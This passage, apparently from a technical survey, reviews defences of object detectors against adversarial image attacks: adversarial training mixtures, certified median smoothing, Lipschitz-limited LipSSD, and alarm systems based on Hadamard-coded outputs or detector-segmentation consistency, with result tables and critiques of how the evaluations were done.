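| Nothing | 75.8% | 6.0% | 19.3% | 18.1% | 6.6% | 63.7% |
| Clean images | 75.8% | 17.1% | 32.7% | 28.1% | 8.3% | 63.9% |
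| CAA 30 | 72.2% | 66.3% | 67.4% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 66.8% |
| EBAD 50 | 68.7% | 66.8% | 68.8% | 66.0% | 49.4% | 64.7% |
| OSFD | 73.5% | 65.1% | 65.2% | 53.5% | 69.1% | 65.4% |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1% | 35.4% | 48.0% | 36.2% | 27.3% | 73.0% |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 73.0% | 69.6% | 70.0% | 64.8% | 68.9% | 67.4% |

Training on OSFD images gave the best overall protection of any single attack, but left the detector weaker against strong EBAD perturbations. Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD images nearly eliminated this weakness and lowered clean mAP by only 0.5 points. Winter and colleagues attribute the improvement to combining attacks with different aims.

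Mixing in clean images reduced robustness far more than it improved clean accuracy. When CAA attacked only a quarter of the training images, clean mAP recovered by about 2 points, but mAP under OSFD fell from 53.0% to 23.0%.

The scores under attack are far better than those in the backbone study, but the tests were probably much easier, partly because most of the test attacks also appear in the training sets. Only CAA and Phantom Sponges are absent from the mixture in the last row, and CAA has the same aim as EBAD and uses similar surrogates. Training on the mixture gained 3.7 points over an undefended detector on Phantom Sponges, the attack least like those in the mixture.

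The more serious problem is that Winter and colleagues appear to have tested each retrained detector on attacks made for the original one. They don't describe making new attacks, and the detector trained on EBAD 50 scored 68.7% on clean images but 70.0% on images attacked with a weaker EBAD setting. An effective attack shouldn't improve a detector's score. Further training on clean images alone also raised mAP under that weaker attack from 22.0% to 48.7%. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the closer match between training and test images, but any change to the weights may also make a perturbation computed for the old ones less effective.

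If so, the results apply to an attacker who has a copy of the original detector but not of the defended one, as could happen when a company retrains a public model and keeps the new weights private. They are little evidence of how well the defense works against an attacker who obtains the new weights.

### Guarantees from median smoothing

As RobustDet's failure shows, testing a defence cannot rule out a stronger attack being found later. A certified defence avoids this problem because it comes with a proof that no perturbation within a given budget can change the output by more than a stated amount.

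Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, developed the first certified defence for object detectors. It works with an existing detector, such as YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN, and needs no retraining:

1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Remove most of the noise from each copy with a denoiser, then run the detector, including NMS.
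3. Put each copy's boxes in a consistent order, so that the same object has the same place in every list.
4. For each place in the list, take the median of every corner coordinate and of the class number.

The median is better than the mean because a few extreme values barely affect it. If a box's left edge is at pixel 100 in nine copies and at pixel 500 in the tenth, the mean is 140 but the median is 100. The mean also gives a weak guarantee, because its bound depends on the full range of possible outputs.

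The guarantee depends on how far an attack can shift the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the width of the cloud, the copies of the attacked image come from nearly the same distribution as the copies of the original. For any perturbation with an L2 norm below ε, the median for the attacked image must lie between two percentiles of the outputs for the original image:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ),  upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

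where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, for example, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If a box's left edge lies between pixels 290 and 310 at those two percentiles, no perturbation within the budget can move its median outside that range. In practice, Chiang and colleagues take slightly wider limits to allow for having only a finite number of copies.

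They then combine the limits for all four edges into 16 extreme boxes and check the one with the lowest IoU with the real object. Suppose the median box fits an object 100 pixels square and each edge can move by 10 pixels. The worst case is a box 80 pixels square inside the object, with an IoU of 0.64, so the detection is certified at a threshold of 0.5. If each edge can move by 15 pixels, the worst IoU is at most 0.49, so the detection is not certified. The class number must also be the same at both limits.

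Ordering the boxes is difficult because an extra box near the start of one noisy copy's list moves every later box down a place, so the coordinates no longer match. Chiang and colleagues therefore group the boxes by class or by area of the image, so that an extra dog box doesn't shift the car boxes, and then sort each group by score or position. They treat a missing box as having infinite coordinates. In the example above, a box missing from more than 7.5% of the copies would have an infinite upper limit and get no certificate.

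The guarantee holds however much the attacker knows, but it covers only very small perturbations. Chiang and colleagues illustrate it with an L2 budget of 0.36. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget allows a typical change of about an eighth of an intensity level per value in a 416 by 416 image. For the same image, a common L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 22.6, about 63 times as large. The method is also slow. Lébé and colleagues report that it used 2,000 passes through the detector for one result, which would take nearly five minutes at the 0.14 seconds that Chow and colleagues measured for one ordinary detection with Faster R-CNN.

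Other proofs apply only to narrow cases. For example, Lébé and colleagues describe a 2025 project that certified a modified YOLOv2 that finds runways in image crops of 128 by 128 pixels.

### Limiting how fast the outputs can change

Lébé and colleagues take a cheaper approach, which limits the network's sensitivity without giving a certificate for each detection. A function g has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if

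‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ K · ‖δ‖₂

for every x and δ, meaning that the output never moves more than K times as far as the input. For layers in sequence, multiplying their constants gives an upper limit for the whole network. Ten layers that could each double a change could together multiply it by 1,024, while ten layers with a constant of 1 could not enlarge it at all.

LipSSD is an SSD detector built almost entirely from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1. For a convolution, this constant is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any input. LipSSD keeps all of a convolution's stretching factors close to 1, not only the largest, because small factors would make gradients fade during training. One pooling layer with overlapping windows has a constant of 3, which loosens the bound for the whole network. The layers that output class scores have this constraint, but those that output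 box positions do not, since nobody knows how well such restricted networks can predict coordinates. The bound therefore doesn't limit how far a box can move.

The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The L2 budget was 3.0 on VOC and 1.0 on both KITTI (driving images) and LARD (simulated views of runways).

| Test set | Detector | Clean | Class attack | Position attack | TOG vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
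| VOC | SSD | 78.7% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| VOC | LipSSD | 56.6% | 16.6% | 33.2% | 37.4% |
| KITTI | SSD | 79.8% | 22.9% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| KITTI | LipSSD | 76.8% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| LARD | SSD | 95.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 16.0% |
| LARD | LipSSD | 94.8% | 22.4% | 20.3% | 47.7% |

LipSSD looks strong on KITTI, losing only 3 points on clean images and less than 1 more under the vanishing attack, but the attack budget was tiny. Because the images were 1,024 pixels square, an L2 norm of 1.0 allowed a typical change of only a seventh of a level per colour value, compared with about 1.5 levels on VOC. When Lébé and colleagues tripled the KITTI budget, mAP under the position attack fell to 48.9% for LipSSD and 7.0% for the ordinary SSD.

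Scores on clean images fell by 22 points on VOC, which has 20 varied classes, and by a small amount on the two specialised datasets. Lébé and colleagues suggest that a more complex model, or a pretrained backbone that obeys the same limits, might reduce the drop on VOC. They also built SLipSSD, a version with a looser limit, which scored 65.1% on clean VOC images but only 7.4% under the class attack. A LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary SSD but no longer to run, because its finished weights fit into ordinary convolution layers.

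Unlike adversarial training, this method doesn't depend on the choice of attack, and the two can be combined. Lébé and colleagues trained both SSD and SLipSSD with Zhang and Wang's rule and tested them with an L2 budget of 5.0. SLipSSD did slightly worse than SSD against the class and position attacks used in training, scoring 13.2% to SSD's 16.8% under the class attack. But it did better against all four attacks not used in training. Under TOG's mislabelling attack, it scored 53.7%, while SSD scored 38.4%.

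The approach also works on detectors without anchors. A restricted version of FCOS, an anchor-free detector, raised mAP under the class attack on KITTI from 35.1% to 69.0%, but lowered it by 4 points on clean images.

### Flagging attacked images

Another option is to leave the detector vulnerable and raise an alarm when an image looks attacked. A car could then slow down or rely on other sensors.

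Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, look for contradictions within a detector's own output. An ordinary detector gives one score per class. Theirs gives each class a code of ones and zeros, and the network predicts every digit separately. In a Hadamard code, any two classes differ in exactly half of the digits. With four classes, for example, the codes could be:

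| Class | Code |
|---|---|
| Person | 1 1 1 1 |
| Car | 1 0 1 0 |
| Dog | 1 1 0 0 |
| Bus | 1 0 0 1 |

If the network predicts 1 0 1 0, the prediction is consistent and the answer is "car". If it predicts 1 1 0 1, no class or mixture of classes fits. Solving for the class probabilities gives 0.5 for person, dog and bus and −0.5 for car, which is impossible. The nearest valid answer is one third for each of the first three classes and zero for car. The corrections needed to reach it add up to 1.0, and this total measures the inconsistency. The system raises an alarm if the corrections in an image differ too much from those in clean images with similar confidence.

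Görnhardt and colleagues tested this on a Faster R-CNN with four forms of TOG, at budgets from 0.25 to 16 levels. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that an attacked image gets a higher alarm score than a clean one. Random guessing would give 50%. The AUC was about 94% for the untargeted, fabrication and mislabelling attacks, but only 70.6% for the vanishing attack, perhaps because an image with few reported objects has few codes to check. The method adds almost no computation, and clean mAP fell only from 41.0% to 40.4%.

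These attacks were not designed to avoid the alarm. An attacker who knew about the codes could add the size of the correction to the loss and search for a perturbation that produces a wrong but consistent code. Görnhardt and colleagues note that gradients pass through every decoding step, which is useful in training but would also help this attacker. Without a test against such an attack, the 94% applies only to attackers who don't know about the defence.

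Chen and colleagues tested their defence against an informed attacker. Their system runs an object detector alongside a segmentation model, which outlines each object, and compares the results. A box and an outline match if they have the same label and overlap enough. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the share of boxes that match and the share of outlines that match, and a low score signals a possible attack. If the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation model finds eight and six match, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67.

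In one study, researchers attacked 1,000 driving images with 40 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 16. The AUC was above 85% for all 30 pairs of models and reached 99.9% for the best. Surprisingly, the best pairs had similar designs and backbones. An attack on one model transferred easily to the other, but caused different mistakes in each.

The informed attacker attacks both models at once and adds a term that rewards agreement between their outputs. Chen and colleagues report these averages for one pair:

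| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 19.8% | 0.91 |
| On the detector only | 0.04% | 7.1% | 0.10 |
| On both models | 0.12% | 0.37% | 0.34 |
| On both, rewarding agreement | 1.2% | 2.7% | 0.52 |

The last attack still ruined both outputs and made them agree more, but not enough to look normal. Even with nearly all the weight on agreement, the AUC was 95%. The mAP scores match those of a RetinaNet and a Mask R-CNN with different backbones, so the attack was probably tested on that pair. Two models with the same backbone might be easier to bring into agreement, so the pairs that did best against an ordinary attacker could do worse against an informed one.

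An AUC of 95% may also be too low for a car. The system processes 20 frames per second, so if it raised false alarms on 1% of clean frames, it would raise one every five seconds on average.

All of these attacks were designed to damage the whole output, which is the easiest damage to notice. Suppose a street scene contains ten cars and a pedestrian, and an attack hides only the pedestrian, and only from the detector. All ten boxes match, as do ten of the eleven outlines, so the consistency score is 0.95. This is higher than the average for clean images, so the system would raise no alarm.
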